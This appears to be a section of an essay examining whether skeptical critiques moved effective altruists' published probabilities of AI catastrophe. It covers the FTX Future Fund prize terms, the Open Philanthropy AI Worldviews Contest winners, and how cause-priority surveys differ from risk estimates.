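MacAskill's first figure covers every existential risk, while his second, about three times as large, covers only AI takeover. For the narrower risk to get the higher figure, either his concern rose or he thought that many AI takeovers wouldn't count as existential catastrophes. Christiano's estimate may not have changed. If an AI takeover would destroy about half of the future's value, a 22% chance of one means an expected loss of 11%, almost the same as his answer from 2019. He also warned in 2019 that his numbers were made up and would be different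 if someone asked him again.

Garfinkel's stated probabilities are consistent with each other, but his later recollection is higher. He said 1% at most in 2020, and later wrote that in 2021 he would have guessed a couple of percent. He may have become more worried in between, or he may have misremembered. Since people may not remember their old probabilities very well, it is better to rely on figures they published at the time.

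The range 80,000 Hours gave in 2017 is hard to use as evidence of movement, for the same reason as Ord's estimate. It is so wide that staff could have gone from 2% to 8%, or back, without leaving it. One employee lowered an estimate because of selection effects, but did so before Sempere's essay appeared.

Karnofsky's change of mind is much better documented than most, but he moved from doubting the AI cause to funding it. AI 2027 credited a critic when its model was changed, but the change affected a predicted date rather than an estimate of risk. The persuasion tournament recorded people's forecasts before and after they argued, and the two sides hardly converged.

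### Half a million dollars for a lower number

In September 2022 the FTX Future Fund offered to pay people who could change its mind. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, published his own probabilities on three questions and a price for moving each one. He thought others had scrutinized the judgments behind the fund's AI spending too little, and that "all of this AI stuff" might be "a misguided sideshow". Beckstead set these terms:

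| Question | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from loss of control, if AGI exists by 2070 | 15% | 7% or 35% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 30% | no prize |

He defined AGI as AI that had changed the world about as much as programs would if they could do every human job for $25 an hour or less.

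The contest had nearly everything needed to tell whether a critique changed the stated probabilities. It fixed the questions and the starting figures, and a large payment would have shown which argument caused a change and how big the change was. The question about catastrophe also asked how likely it was if AGI were developed, so faster AI progress would have been less likely to hide the effect of a good critique.

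The thresholds were slightly easier for skeptics to meet than they look. Moving from 15% to 7% means dividing the odds by about 2.3, while moving up to 35% means multiplying them by 3.1. For the larger prize, the odds had to fall by a factor of 5.7 or rise by a factor of 17. A critique three times as likely to look strong if there is no catastrophe as if there is one would have moved Beckstead from 15% to 5.6%, enough to earn $500,000.

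He also offered $200,000 for the best standard critique of any of his positions, even if it didn't move him that far. He named Karnofsky's 2012 post and Garfinkel's 2021 review as past work that might have qualified. He said the reviews of Carlsmith's report were helpful to varying degrees but would not have won large prizes. Those reviews included estimates of 0.00002% from Thorstad and 0.5% from Aschenbrenner, so Beckstead had evidently read estimates much lower than his own without coming close to adopting them.

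Entrants might reasonably doubt that people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI risk would admit it was a mistake. Beckstead raised this problem himself and arranged for a panel of superforecasters to review some entries and award any prizes the fund had wrongly withheld. Neither he nor the panel finished, because FTX went bankrupt before the December deadline and the Future Fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note saying the prizes were very unlikely to be paid.

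### Open Philanthropy's contest

Open Philanthropy (2023) called its AI Worldviews Contest the "spiritual successor" to the Future Fund's, and hoped it would encourage people to publish work they had already started. The prizes were much smaller, totaling $225,000 for six essays, and the judges could award them without changing any probability.

Some people also questioned the choice of judges, who were Open Philanthropy employees. In the comments on *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (2023), one reader thought the contest would be more credible if the judges represented a wider range of perspectives. Jason Schukraft, who ran the contest, said he also worried about groupthink, and that the judges might fail to recognize an excellent point from somebody with a very different background. Open Philanthropy had considered using outside judges.

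There were 135 entries. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, listed these winners:

| Prize | Winner | Main claim |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow | Financial markets don't expect transformative AI within 30 years |
| $50,000 | Quintin Pope | Human evolution is no evidence that AI will suddenly outgrow its alignment |
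| $37,500 | David Wheaton | AI has less than a 1% chance of being deceptively aligned by default |
| $37,500 | Zach Freitas-Groff | Comparisons with past events can give a starting estimate for AI takeover |
| $25,000 | Michael Cohen | Training AI to imitate people is probably safe from an existential point of view |
| $25,000 | Alex Bates | Handling uncertainty properly makes low-risk worlds more likely |

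Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for the persuasion tournament, which it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's later research.

The essay on markets was the most disputed winner. People who expect AI to make them very rich soon, or to kill them, have less reason to save, so lenders should be able to demand high interest rates. Long-term rates weren't high, so the essay concluded that investors expected neither. Several readers thought this was obvious and showed only that investors hadn't been paying attention. One entrant answered that traders lose money when they are wrong, so their opinion is at least some evidence. Barnett, who later co-founded Mechanize, agreed that investors didn't expect such AI but doubted that expecting it would raise rates, since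 excitement about AI might make people keener to invest, which could push rates down.

In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates examined estimates like Carlsmith's, in which a catastrophe requires several steps. One unlikely step is enough to make the catastrophe unlikely, and Bates argued that people's intuitions miss this when they combine several uncertain probabilities. Suppose there are three steps, and the true chance of each is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. The total risk is below 1% in half of the possible worlds and 73% in one out of eight. Most worlds are therefore fairly safe, but the average risk is still 12.5%, the same as if each step had a 50% chance. A person should state this average as their probability.

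Readers raised this objection in the comments, and one thought the essay's headline figure should have been its average of 9.7%. Sevilla thought treating the steps as independent was a bigger problem, and this is one of the errors in Yudkowsky's "multiple stage fallacy". The essay might still be a good reason to find out which kind of world we live in, since a few discoveries could lower the estimate a lot.

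One reader guessed from the winning entries that Open Philanthropy must now be less worried about AI. Schukraft replied that its staff had no single view and that the entries hadn't collectively moved the judges' views "a ton". The judges had been looking for the best challenges to their position, so it wasn't surprising that the winning entries were more skeptical than the judges were. They didn't endorse every argument and sometimes rewarded a clear case for a conclusion they rejected.

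"Not a ton" could mean some movement, but the announcement gives no probabilities from before or after the contest. Another reader asked whether any entry had changed a panelist's estimate or clarified an important disagreement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written a rebuttal to the markets essay, complained that nobody outside could tell which points the judges had found useful. Open Philanthropy paid for skeptical work and read it. But Beckstead had published his starting figures and Open Philanthropy didn't publish the judges', so outsiders can't measure how much the contest changed the judges' estimates.

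### Priority is not probability

The Effective Altruism Survey covers more of the movement than the few well-known people who publish their probabilities, but it asks how much priority respondents give to different causes. Those priorities also depend on how much people think further work would help, so they can rise even when estimates of the risk fall. If you cut your estimate of the risk from 10% to 5%, but come to believe that a project could remove 2% of the risk rather than 0.5%, the project looks twice as good as before, and AI would move up your list.

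It can work the other way too. One Forum writer, who edits AI safety research, took a 6% chance of AI destroying the world as a starting point and still gave a tenth of their income to the Against Malaria Foundation. The writer supposed that some projects could cut the risk by a tenth, and gave people a 10% chance of identifying them and a 10% chance of carrying them out. For a world of eight billion people, that comes to

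8 billion × 6% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 480,000 lives

At $4,000 per life saved by preventing malaria, AI safety would be the better choice if all this cost less than $1.92 billion. The writer thought both chances of success were too high and chose malaria. But the superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave AI the largest share of an imaginary budget, even though they thought extinction very unlikely.

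Each survey also samples a somewhat different group. If AI attracts new members while people who care mainly about poverty drift away, as Bouchard did, the average priority given to AI can rise without anyone changing their mind.

Statements from 2026 suggest that concern remains high among prominent people who work on AI. Axios reported figures of 10% to 20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 10% to 25% for Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, though Hinton called all such numbers wild guesses. Christiano, a leading researcher, warned in November of a high risk of takeover within three years, but his warning does not show whether many years of skeptical writing had changed how worried he was.
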